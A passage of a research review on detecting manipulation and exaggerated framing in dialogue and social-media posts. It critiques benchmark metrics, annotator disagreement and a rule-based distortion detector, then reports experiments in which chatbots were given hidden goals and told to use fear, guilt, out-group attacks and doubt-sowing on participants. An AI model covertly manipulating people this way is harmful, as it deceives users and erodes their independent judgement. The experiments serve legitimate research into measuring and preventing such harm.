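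They report that this raised GPT-4o's macro F1 for naming techniques on MultiManip from 0.34 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 0.37. But the reported precision is 0.31 and the recall is 0.20. Macro F1 can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall, about 0.26 here, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The results for individual techniques, from MentalManip's test set, look much worse. With the two-stage method, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.13 for denial, 0.05 for feigned innocence and 0.01 for accusation. The average over all eleven techniques is about 0.08, no better than when the researchers simply gave the model two examples. Yet they report an overall macro F1 of 0.47 for the same test.

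The very low scores may be wrong too. In Wang and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4 Turbo identified 86 percent of denials, while Khanna and colleagues report between 6 and 10 percent for GPT-4o. The earlier prompt stated that every dialogue was manipulative, which made the task easier. Even so, only 18 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's denial labels were right, and its F1 was about 0.30 for denial, compared with 0.61 for intimidation.

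Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, addressed the reliance on scripts. Their dataset, ReaMent, has 5,000 short dialogues from transcripts of unscripted web videos, including interviews, group discussions and everyday activities. The speech has the hesitations and interruptions that film dialogue usually lacks. But people may behave differently when they know a video will be public than they would in private.

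On the ReaMent dialogues that all annotators had labelled the same way, GPT-5 Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 70 percent it would have scored by flagging everything. It caught 95 percent of the manipulative dialogues but also flagged about 85 percent of the non-manipulative ones. On LegalCon, a collection of courtroom exchanges, it missed more than half of the manipulative ones. The formal language of a courtroom may make manipulation look like ordinary questioning.

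Small models did better after training. Gao and colleagues had a larger model write extra dialogues and explain why each was or wasn't manipulative. They trained small models on these explanations first and on yes-or-no answers last. The best of them, Phi-3.5-Mini, reached 81 percent accuracy on ReaMent. *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues, 2025) reports 83 percent on MentalManip with a small Llama model that was first trained to point out the manipulative lines. Another language model had chosen those lines, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

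Even 81 percent accuracy would be too low for monitoring ordinary conversations. Phi-3.5-Mini caught 83 percent of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the rest. At those rates, if one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, fewer than 4 percent of the conversations it flagged would be manipulative. Everyday harmless conversations might, however, be easier to recognise than those in ReaMent.

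### Disagreement about intent

Annotators agreed less on the newer datasets than on MentalManip, with a kappa of 0.52 for ReaMent and 0.43 for MultiManip. MentalManip's film dialogue may be easier to label because screenwriters usually want the audience to notice a character's intentions. Some of its annotators also recognised the films, so they knew more about the characters than the excerpts revealed. Others reported that after long sessions they began to see manipulation everywhere.

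In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people disagree about. They used a language model to write scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager, then had people edit the scenes. They collected judgements on each of the 1,021 scenes from a teenager aged 18 or 19, a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert.

| Question | Kappa |
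|---|---|
| **Did the target give in?** | 0.91 |
| **How clearly is influence present?** | 0.41 |
| **How openly does the influencer express the intention?** | 0.30 |
| **How serious could the consequences be?** | 0.14 |

The first figure overstates agreement because it excludes the many "hard to assess" answers. Still, the annotators agreed far more about the outcome than about how open the influencer was or how much harm could follow.

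In one scene, a mother tells her son that nobody will take him seriously if he wears ripped jeans to school. A teenage annotator thought she wanted to stop him expressing himself, while a communication expert thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance. Both said she had expressed her intention openly. More context might not settle this disagreement, because they mostly differ over how to describe the same wish.

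Researchers often deal with disagreement by testing only on dialogues where the annotators were unanimous. This removes 27 percent of MentalManip and 33 percent of ReaMent, and most of the accuracy figures above come from the remaining dialogues. Filtering this way makes the labels more reliable but excludes the most disputed conversations, which a detector in real use would still have to judge.

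### Candidates chosen by a language model

Manipulation is rare enough in ordinary conversation that annotators would waste most of their time on a random sample. Wang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 Turbo to search a collection of 220,579 film exchanges for manipulative dialogues. When they checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, only 464 were manipulative. They used these judgements to train a second model, which picked the dialogues most likely to be manipulative from all those GPT-4 Turbo had flagged.

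They also searched for 175 phrases that websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive" and "it was not intentional". This search would have found Tom's messages to Leila, whether or not he was being honest. But the dataset excludes any manipulative dialogue that GPT-4 Turbo missed and that contained none of these phrases.

This can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 manipulative dialogues and the search finds 600 of them. A new detector catches 90 percent of those 600 but only 10 percent of the 400 that the search missed. Its recall is 0.90 on the dataset but 0.58 on the whole collection. If the new detector and the search model have the same weaknesses, the error will probably be largest for quiet manipulation.

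This problem is worse in MultiManip. Khanna and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B extract conversations that showed a particular technique and, separately, conversations with no manipulation. People then checked and labelled the results, but they were less likely to see conversations that the model could not clearly place in either group.

Gao and colleagues partly corrected for this. They started with 102,000 dialogues, selected candidates with a language model and MentalManip's phrases, and added a random sample of those neither method had flagged. The annotators' labels for that sample could show how many manipulative dialogues the search missed. More than 92,000 dialogues went unlabelled. If even 2 percent of them were manipulative, over 1,800 were missed, compared with the 3,417 manipulative dialogues in ReaMent.

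## A detector for exaggerated framing in influencer posts

A financial commentator can correctly report that markets fell 0.3 percent and call it a "CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE". The alarm is out of proportion to the news, but a fact-checker who tests only the figure will find nothing wrong, and the post doesn't leave out anything important. Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), who built a detector for such posts, give this example in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*

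The paper defines rhetorical distortion as framing whose prominence, urgency, novelty or emotional intensity exceeds what the underlying information warrants. Applying this definition requires comparing a post's wording with the facts, but the detector looks only for cues in the wording.

### Five kinds of exaggeration

| Dimension | What it covers | Typical phrases |
|---|---|---|
| **Significance inflation** | Claiming more importance than the facts support | "changes everything", "unprecedented" |
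| **Anxiety manufacturing** | Making readers fear for their own job, money, skills or future | "you'll be left behind", "too late" |
| **Novelty claims** | Claiming exclusive or hidden knowledge | "nobody is talking about this", "hidden truth" |
| **Loaded language** | Words or typography more emotional than the content needs | "catastrophic", "insane", insults, capitals |
| **Temporal distortion** | Explicit urgency labels | "BREAKING", "just dropped" |

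A post can have several of these labels. Only the author's own words count, so quoting someone else's outburst is not distortion. An intense adjective alone is loaded language, and it becomes significance inflation only if the post also claims outsized importance. A superlative backed by a number, such as "largest IPO on record, valued at $3.28T", is neither.

A post counts as anxiety manufacturing only if it contains a threat to the reader. Admitting fear or reporting a market crash isn't enough, so the rule excludes a good deal of honest writing that a broader "appeal to fear" label would catch. The rule for temporal distortion is much cruder, because it counts an urgency label whether or not the news is urgent.

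### How a post moves through the pipeline

The detector first searches each post for 49 strong patterns, which people rarely use neutrally, and 35 weak ones, which are more ambiguous. It then applies 11 exclusion patterns, which cancel weak matches in harmless contexts but never cancel strong ones. For example, "too late" is a weak match for anxiety, but an exclusion cancels it in "never too late to learn".

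The remaining matches give the post a confidence score:

*confidence = min(0.95, 0.35 × strong matches + 0.15 × weak matches)*

If a post has a match but scores below 0.70, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labels it without being given the matches, so that they don't influence the result. If the score is 0.70 or more, the model gets the matched phrases and checks the proposed labels. It also checks posts whose only matches were cancelled. A post with no matches gets no label and doesn't go to the model.

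Suppose the first post reads, "Markets fell 0.3 percent. CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE. Act NOW." In the published sample of patterns, "catastrophic" is a strong match and the capitals are a weak one, so the score is 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.50. GPT-4o-mini therefore labels the post from scratch. It would probably choose the label "loaded language", and it might add "anxiety manufacturing" because of "Act NOW".

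The second post reads, "BREAKING: a new AI model is out. This changes everything, and you'll be left behind if you ignore it." It has three strong matches, each from a different dimension. Their scores add up to 1.05, which the formula caps at 0.95. GPT-4o-mini receives all three phrases and selects which labels to keep.

The civil comment about Mill Road would probably match nothing, so it would get no label, however good the language model was.

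The formula mattered less than whether a post matched any pattern. In the study, 11,237 of 13,060 posts, or 86 percent, matched none. Another 1,691 had at least one uncancelled match, but the published counts imply that only 33 of them reached 0.70. The model then had a lot of influence on the matched posts, removing every label from 31 percent, changing the labels on another 31 percent and keeping them on the rest.

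This design uses little compute because the model processes only one post in seven, and anyone can inspect the rules. However, the detector can't find exaggeration expressed in words that nobody listed.

Fixed rules can also discard useful evidence in a classifier's scores. Bluesky uses a commercial classifier to score images, then applies rules that turn some of the scores into labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 harmful image posts that this system had missed. In 22, a relevant score fell just short of its threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given a high score in a category that the rules ignored.

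### Agreement with human annotators

Two members of Yu and colleagues' team labelled 198 posts without seeing the detector's output. For posts on X, they judged only the tweet, not the replies. The team weighted the results to estimate how the detector performs on creators' text across the whole collection.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any distortion** | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
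| **Temporal distortion** | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| **Significance inflation** | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Loaded language** | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| **Novelty claims** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| **Anxiety manufacturing** | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Overall, nearly four in ten flags were wrong and the detector missed about half of the distorted posts.

The detector scored best on temporal distortion, with an F1 of 0.87. This shows that it can find explicit urgency labels such as "BREAKING", but not that it can tell false urgency from real urgency. The task was easy because the annotators and the detector were both looking for these labels. The annotators also found only four posts with them, so one more error could have changed the score considerably.

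The detector failed almost completely on manufactured anxiety. Many posts that deserved the label never reached the language model because they contained no listed phrase. For example, the personal-finance video title "Your money is about to be worth a lot less" is clearly meant to worry viewers about their savings, but it contains none of the phrases.

The rules proposed the anxiety manufacturing label only 73 times. The model kept 30 of these labels and added 254 of its own to posts it had received for other reasons, usually a match for loaded language. The annotators rarely agreed with the additions.

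Applying the anxiety label correctly requires judging what the writer is trying to do to the reader. A furious post about a politician may use the same words as one that tells readers they are about to lose their jobs, but only the second threatens them personally. The model received mostly posts with emotional words and seems to have treated strong emotion as a sign of a threat. When the researchers repeated the work with GPT-4o, a larger model, the two models' anxiety labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.11, compared with 0.70 for temporal distortion.

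Difficulty in judging intent doesn't explain every failure, though. The annotators agreed perfectly on novelty claims, which they could judge from what a post asserts, yet the detector's F1 was only 0.09. The sample had six such posts, so the low score may be partly due to chance, but the list of phrases could also be too short.

The detector's F1 for anxiety was 0.62 in a separate sample of 60 sets of replies, so 0.03 isn't a fixed limit. The researchers didn't weight that sample, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the detector clearly identified some threats to readers. Running a stronger model on every post would probably give better results on creators' text, though it would cost more and the model would need its own validation.

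### Bugs that the output hid

An earlier version of the detector was much worse. Yu and colleagues audited it by having Anthropic's Claude label posts without access to the detector's output. The audit exposed several faults in the rules.

The worst error was in the pattern for words in all capitals, which ignored case and so matched any word of four or more letters. It fired on 78 percent of posts. Another rule required two weak matches before a post could go to the model, so a post whose only match was "unprecedented" was never sent. Several Chinese patterns matched ordinary words, such as the words for "largest" and "first". An exclusion could also rule out a whole dimension instead of cancelling only its weak matches.

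These faults were hard to see in the final labels. The faulty version flagged between 1 and 14 percent of posts on each platform, which looks reasonable, so an engineer who checked only the totals would have had little reason to suspect that one pattern was matching nearly everything.

The researchers fixed the rules and tightened the instructions to the language model, then tested the old and new versions against human labels on the same texts, leaving out X. F1 for any distortion rose from 0.24 to 0.52. They drew the test posts after making the changes and kept them separate from the audit posts, so the improvement doesn't come from tuning the detector to its own test.

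Claude's labels matched the human ones only moderately, with an F1 of about 0.60, so they were good enough to help find bugs but not to replace human labels in the final test.

The faulty version ranked the same three platforms highest, in the same order. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it shows that a stable ranking is poor evidence that the labels are accurate.

### The platform effect

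The 13,060 posts came from 330 accounts on six platforms. The researchers chose accounts to cover a range of subjects and of expected distortion levels, then collected each account's latest 20 to 50 posts in July 2026. The results therefore describe these accounts, not the platforms as a whole.

Each account's Distortion Index is the average of five percentages, one for each label, that measure how many of its posts have that label. An account that uses loaded language in 20 percent of its posts and has no other labels scores 4.

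| Platform | Average index | Average characters examined |
|---|---|---|
| **X, tweets with replies** | 7.74 | 521 |
| **YouTube** | 3.30 | 419 |
| **X, tweets alone** | 2.17 | About 250 |
| **Bluesky** | 1.46 | 191 |
| **Weibo** | 0.97 | 113 |
| **Newsletters and RSS feeds** | 0.78 | 255 |
| **Reddit** | 0.78 | 201 |

Yu and colleagues report that platform mattered far more than subject. Partial η² was 0.49 for platform and 0.09 for subject. This statistic is the share of variation between accounts that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside.

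The first figure is misleading as a description of influencers because the researchers combined each tweet on X with up to five replies, which they didn't do on the other platforms. Part of the "platform effect" therefore comes from other people's words. Political accounts on X, for example, averaged 12.6 on the combined text but only 2.5 when the researchers scored the tweets without the replies.

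With replies excluded, tweets still scored significantly higher than newsletters, Reddit or Weibo, but not significantly differently from YouTube or Bluesky. When the researchers left out X altogether, platform still had a significant effect, but subject did not. Longer texts also have more chances to match a pattern. The odds of a flag on X were 10.3 times those for newsletters and RSS feeds, and 6.2 times after the researchers adjusted for length.

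The comparison with Chinese posts is even less certain. Weibo scored low because its posts are short. After adjustment for length, the odds of a flag were 2.3 times as high for Weibo posts as for newsletters and RSS feeds. But some Chinese patterns still wrongly flagged factual news, so the researchers draw no conclusion about language.

### Replies under a tweet

For 43 accounts on X, the researchers scored tweets and their replies separately. The replies had an average index of 7.65, about 3.5 times the tweets' average of 2.17. Replies scored higher for 36 of the 43 accounts. The largest difference was in loaded language, which appeared in 25 percent of the sets of replies and 4 percent of the tweets.

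Each set combines up to five replies, and one emotional reply is enough to flag the whole set, so the ratio doesn't mean that a typical reply is 3.5 times as distorted as a tweet. When the researchers cut the replies to the length of the tweet, the ratio fell to 1.5. The first reply alone scored 1.29, less than the tweet, although it was much shorter.

A short calculation shows how much the grouping matters. The first reply contained loaded language 5.6 percent of the time. If each of five replies independently had that chance, the probability that at least one contained it would be

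*1 − (1 − 0.056)⁵ = 0.25*

This matches the rate for the sets of replies. Real replies aren't independent and some sets have fewer than five, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, grouping alone could turn a small difference between single messages into a very large one.

Someone who reads down the page does see more exaggerated framing in the replies than in the tweets. Among the 26 posts where the two annotators labelled both the tweet and its replies, one annotator flagged 3 tweets and 21 sets of replies, and the other flagged 5 tweets and 16 sets of replies. But X chose which replies to show first. If its ranking favours emotional replies, the full set could be calmer.

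### Toxicity under another name

The detector's definition of loaded language includes insults. Its strong patterns cover insults and profanity, and "stupid" is a weak match. Piskorski and colleagues instead put insults under name-calling and keep loaded language for other emotional wording. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), like the detector, has some overlap between the two, since it illustrates loaded language with a complaint about how "stupid and petty" things have become in Washington.

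This matters because the reply result depends heavily on loaded language:

| | Tweets | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Loaded language** | 4.0% | 25.0% |
| **Anxiety manufacturing** | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| **Significance inflation** | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| **Temporal distortion** | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| **Novelty claims** | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| **Average of all five** | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| **Average of the last three** | 1.7% | 1.6% |

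Loaded language accounts for about 77 percent of the difference between the two indexes. Most of the rest comes from anxiety manufacturing, a label the model usually added to posts it had received because of loaded language. On the three remaining dimensions, the tweets score slightly higher than the replies.

Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the loaded replies were insulting. If most were, the study largely repeats the known finding that people are rude in replies, which a toxicity classifier could also have shown. Such a classifier would miss replies that were melodramatic but polite, so the detector adds something if most were of that kind.

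Evidence from Bluesky makes the first possibility plausible. Singh and colleagues found that 96 percent of the posts Bluesky had labelled "rude" were replies, compared with 12 percent of all labelled posts. This evidence is only supporting, because Bluesky's moderators mostly see reported posts, and people may report rude replies more often than other rude posts. The study's annotators, who saw each reply without its context, considered only 51 percent of the "rude" posts harmful.

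The language model could also have inflated the reply scores. Yue found that language models tend to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity, and that words like it are more common deep in a thread. Among non-toxic news comments, 23 percent of those that started a thread contained such a word, compared with 61 percent of those at least six replies deep. Yue didn't test GPT-4o-mini and studied toxicity rather than distortion, but a similar bias would make ordinary replies look distorted.

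It probably doesn't explain most of the gap here. More than nine in ten loaded-language labels began with a match to a listed word rather than with the model's judgement. Precision was higher on the 60 sets of replies (0.89) than on creators' text (0.62), and both human annotators also found the gap. Yue suggests a more direct check, a placebo test that counts flags only on comments people consider clean. If those flags were still more common among replies, the detector would be creating part of the gap.

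The researchers could find out how much of the result comes from toxicity by removing insults and profanity from the definition and the rules, then comparing tweets and replies again. They could also run a toxicity classifier on the same texts. Until someone does this, the reply result is better evidence of heated language than of manipulation.

### The missing check against evidence

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector never checks whether the evidence justifies a post's framing. If markets had fallen 30 percent, "CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE" would match the same patterns and get the same score of 0.50. GPT-4o-mini might remove the label if the post included the figure, because a 30 percent fall is huge. But if the post left the figure out, neither the rules nor the model would have anything to compare the words with.

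Tweets from The New York Times averaged 6.8 on the Distortion Index, mostly because 34 percent of them had urgency labels. Some of these tweets probably announced events that really were urgent, but the detector would still count their labels as distortion.

The detector can also miss exaggeration in calm writing. The invented Mill Road article focused disproportionately on one injured child, but it might not contain any listed words.

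Even a single adjective can be hard to classify. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, studied promotional words in applications for medical research grants. They found that the same word can be hype in one context and plain description in another. "Creative" is promotional in "innovative and creative leader" but not in a company's name. GPT-4o-mini classified 83 percent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 82 percent for a person who had not seen the guidelines and 73 percent for labeling every sentence as hype.

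This suggests that GPT-4o-mini can identify whether a particular word sounds promotional, but not that it can determine whether the praise is deserved, because the guidelines mostly left that question out. Under the guidelines, "revolutionary" counted as hype almost automatically, and the annotators labeled it hype in all 50 cases. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin really was revolutionary, and that people can know whether a discovery is revolutionary only after seeing what it achieves.

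A detector that has the evidence behind a claim can check more directly whether the claim is proportionate to it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding overstated claims in research papers. The system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, searches the rest of the paper for the relevant results, and scores from 0 to 1 how far the claim goes beyond them.

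In one demonstration, the researchers changed the wording of a claim but not the evidence for it. A version that claimed to "formally prove" something scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.10. A list of suspicious words could not reliably detect whether the evidence supports the wording, because "formally prove" is appropriate in a paper that contains a proof.

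The scores are still rough. Human ratings of 30 claims agreed with the reference scores at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha. The best model without special training reached 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and a smaller model with special training reached 0.58. The reference scores came from language models, so a model could do well partly by making the same mistakes.

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from research papers with news reports or tweets about them. Tweets made the finding more general in 67 percent of cases and news reports in 43 percent, for example by turning a result about fathers into one about all parents. But annotators with relevant degrees often disagreed about the changes, with a kappa of about 0.2 for cause and effect, certainty and generality. The best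 models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.58 on these three features.

Checking whether a post exaggerates an event is hard even with the source at hand, and influencers' posts usually don't include one. A detector would first have to find reliable evidence about the event, then decide how much alarm or excitement that evidence justified. The second step is partly a value judgement, because two people can agree that a new law will cost the average household £200 a year and still disagree about whether "devastating" is a fair description.

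### What the flags would mean on 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform runs the detector on 100,000 posts, 10 percent of which are distorted. With a recall of 0.51, the detector catches 5,100 of the 10,000 distorted posts. If its precision is 0.62, those 5,100 posts are 62 percent of all the posts it flags, so it also wrongly flags about 3,100 of the other 90,000 posts, a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent.

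Now suppose only 1 percent of the posts are distorted and the error rates stay the same.

| | 10% distorted | 1% distorted |
|---|---|---|
| **Distorted posts** | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **Correct flags** | 5,100 | 510 |
| **Wrong flags** | 3,100 | 3,400 |
| **Distorted posts missed** | 4,900 | 490 |
| **Precision** | 62% | 13% |

At 1 percent, roughly seven in eight flags are wrong.

The 10 percent figure is an assumption and may be too high for the study's data. Outside X, the detector flagged about 5 percent of posts. With a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.51, this suggests that about 6 percent were distorted and that the false alarm rate was closer to 2 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, precision would then be about 21 percent, which is better than 13 percent but still poor.

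On the lowest-scoring platforms, the detector flagged 3.4 percent of posts from newsletters and RSS feeds and 3.6 percent of posts from Reddit. Even with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, more than half of these flags could be mistakes, so small differences between such platforms mean very little.

The calculation also shows why the number of flags is a bad measure of how common distortion is. Between the two columns, distorted posts fall by a factor of ten, but flags fall only from about 8,200 to 3,900. A researcher who counted flags would conclude that distortion had roughly halved.

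The detector's error rates may differ between collections. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that any such estimate needs an assumption about what remains stable. The table is based on the assumption that the detector flags the same share of distorted posts, and the same share of undistorted posts, in each collection. This would be reasonable for two finance sites that differ only in how many writers exaggerate, but less so for a gardening forum, where honest writers might rarely use words like "panic" and so set off fewer false alarms. A researcher could instead assume that a flag is equally likely to be right everywhere, in which case precision would stay at 62 percent. Wu and Resnick show that the choice of assumption matters more for weak classifiers than for strong ones.

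The safest solution is to label a sample from the platform in question, but this takes a lot of work when distortion is rare. Singh and colleagues needed two samples to assess Bluesky's moderation. They checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 84 percent were harmful. They also read 1,000 random posts and found only 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6. Precision was therefore high, but recall was only 0.22, a rough estimate because it rests on 27 posts. If 1 percent of posts were distorted, annotators would have to read about 5,000 random posts to find 50 examples.

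### Scores in a commercial product

The project also runs in a commercial product, TopCited.ai, whose name appears on the paper's title page, so the researchers may have an interest in the detector's success. But they also published unfavorable results, including the F1 of 0.03.

The product rounds an account's Distortion Index to a whole number. BBC News has a 13 on X, one of the highest scores in the paper's list. Its own tweets average 0.4, while the replies under them average 12.0. Most people would take a high score beside an organisation's name as a judgement of that organisation, but this one comes almost entirely from other people's replies.

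Yu and colleagues warn against reading the combined scores this way and recommend measuring tweets and replies separately. A product could follow that advice by showing a separate score for each. It could also show the phrases that triggered each flag, so readers could check whether "BREAKING" or "catastrophic" was justified.

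## Do manipulative words change minds? Experiments with AI persuaders

A moderator can't tell from a flagged word such as "catastrophic" whether a post changes anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have to show people messages and measure what they believe and do afterwards. Chatbots make such experiments easier to run because a researcher can give each of several thousand participants a conversation partner and vary only its instructions.

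### How the DeepMind experiments worked

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and began by giving a view of it on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions.

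Under "explicit steering", the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against high-speed rail, and told it to pursue that goal with particular manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to use the cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. People in the control condition turned over cards with short arguments or reviews instead of talking to the model.

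The cards were one-sided too. A participant whose cards favoured one sleeping tablet read three good reviews of it and three bad reviews of the alternative. The experiments therefore compare kinds of slanted information, and can't show how people would have responded to balanced information or none.

Participants counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale toward the side the model or the cards favoured. If they already leaned that way, their belief counted as stronger when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

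The researchers also measured behaviour. Participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake a small bonus on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained at the end.

### A language model as judge

The researchers looked for eight cues in the model's responses: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. None of these covers selective use of facts, although all three conditions involved it. A judge looking only for these cues would have no reason to flag the civil comment about Mill Road.

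A second language model checked every response in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common cues.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues appeared independently at these rates, 84 percent of five-response conversations would contain at least one under explicit steering, and 37 percent under non-explicit steering. The experiment therefore compares frequent manipulative cues with occasional ones rather than with none.

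The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 95 percent of the time, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94. The researchers also built a harder test from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and none that were obviously free of manipulation. On this test, the judge's accuracy was 57 percent and its precision was 0.70, measured against two people's labels.

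The human annotators may have been wrong in some of those cases. When experts labelled a small number of the hard examples, they agreed with the judge more than with the other annotators. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned a fairly stable idea of manipulation. But the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance, and their agreement with the other annotators was slightly below zero. There was hardly any consensus on the right labels for these examples.

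The difference between the two conditions is more credible than either rate. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, without promoting a side, the judge flagged 1.9 percent of responses, so it doesn't label everything manipulative. It may still mistake forceful but honest arguments for manipulation, because a judge that sees only the conversation can't always tell whether a danger is exaggerated.

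The simulated conversations are also a poor substitute for real ones when measuring how often the judge flags responses. With a language model playing the participant, the judge flagged 64.5 percent of responses under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people.

### The effects on participants

The percentages below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

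| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy: changed sides** | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| **Policy: strengthened belief** | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| **Policy: signed petition** | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| **Policy: donated** | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance: changed sides** | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| **Finance: strengthened belief** | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| **Finance: staked bonus** | 62% | 60% | 52% |
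| **Health: changed sides** | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| **Health: strengthened belief** | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| **Health: paid for trial** | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had the largest effects in finance, perhaps partly because a conversation lets people ask about an unfamiliar subject and partly because the finance cards did so little to strengthen beliefs. Behaviour changed less than belief. Conversations with the model raised the share of people who changed sides by nearly 30 percentage points, and the share who staked their bonus by 8 to 10. In policy, the small increase in donations could be due to chance.

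In health, the model did no better than the cards on most measures, and under non-explicit steering it was significantly worse at strengthening beliefs. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health than about the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect its built-in caution about health made it dull to talk to. The health cards also had an advantage because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users.

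Outcomes also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take an action but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. However, these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they don't show that the model influenced people more in one country than in another. Participants also discussed different policies in different countries, such as farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the United States.

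### Why counting cues does not predict influence

In the policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but raised the share of people who changed sides only from 46 to 49 percent. A cue detector would identify which version had been told to manipulate, but its counts would greatly exaggerate the difference in influence.

The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect from the extra cues. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points fewer people changing sides to 10 points more.

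The instruction to manipulate made a clearer difference in the finance and health experiments. In finance, it significantly increased the share of people who strengthened their beliefs, and in health it raised both belief measures. But the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in either experiment.

Even in health, cues may not explain the difference. Participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), so it may simply have been a better conversation partner. The instructions also differed in another way, since only the other version was told not to deceive.

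Akbulut and colleagues then checked whether particular cues were associated with changes in belief or behaviour. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other people or institutions were associated with more belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in both belief and behaviour.

These correlations don't show which cues work, because the researchers didn't randomly assign individual cues. An appeal to fear could have no effect and still seem to backfire if the model uses it more often on people who keep disagreeing. Suppose that of 100 open-minded participants, 60 change sides and the model uses fear on 20. Of 100 stubborn participants, 20 change sides and the model uses fear on 60. If fear makes no difference within either group, 30 percent of the people who heard an appeal to fear change sides, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

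The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The findings are useful as ideas for later experiments but not as a basis for weighting the cues in a detector.

The experiments make fear look like a doubtful sign of effective manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, gives the example of a model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful health decision. That would certainly be manipulative, but a classifier that counts cues can't distinguish an appeal to fear that works from one that fails.

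Participants weren't good at recognising one-sidedness either. In the policy conversations, they rated the model's balance and objectivity 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering. Both ratings are above the midpoint, although the model was secretly arguing for one side in every conversation.

### Persuasion by facts

If manipulative cues don't make a chatbot persuasive, information may. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their average rating with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

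Participants had to complete only two turns of conversation but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by about 10.5 points on average, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, an earlier model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, a technique built around listening and sharing personal experiences, also did worse. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only about 0.4 points.

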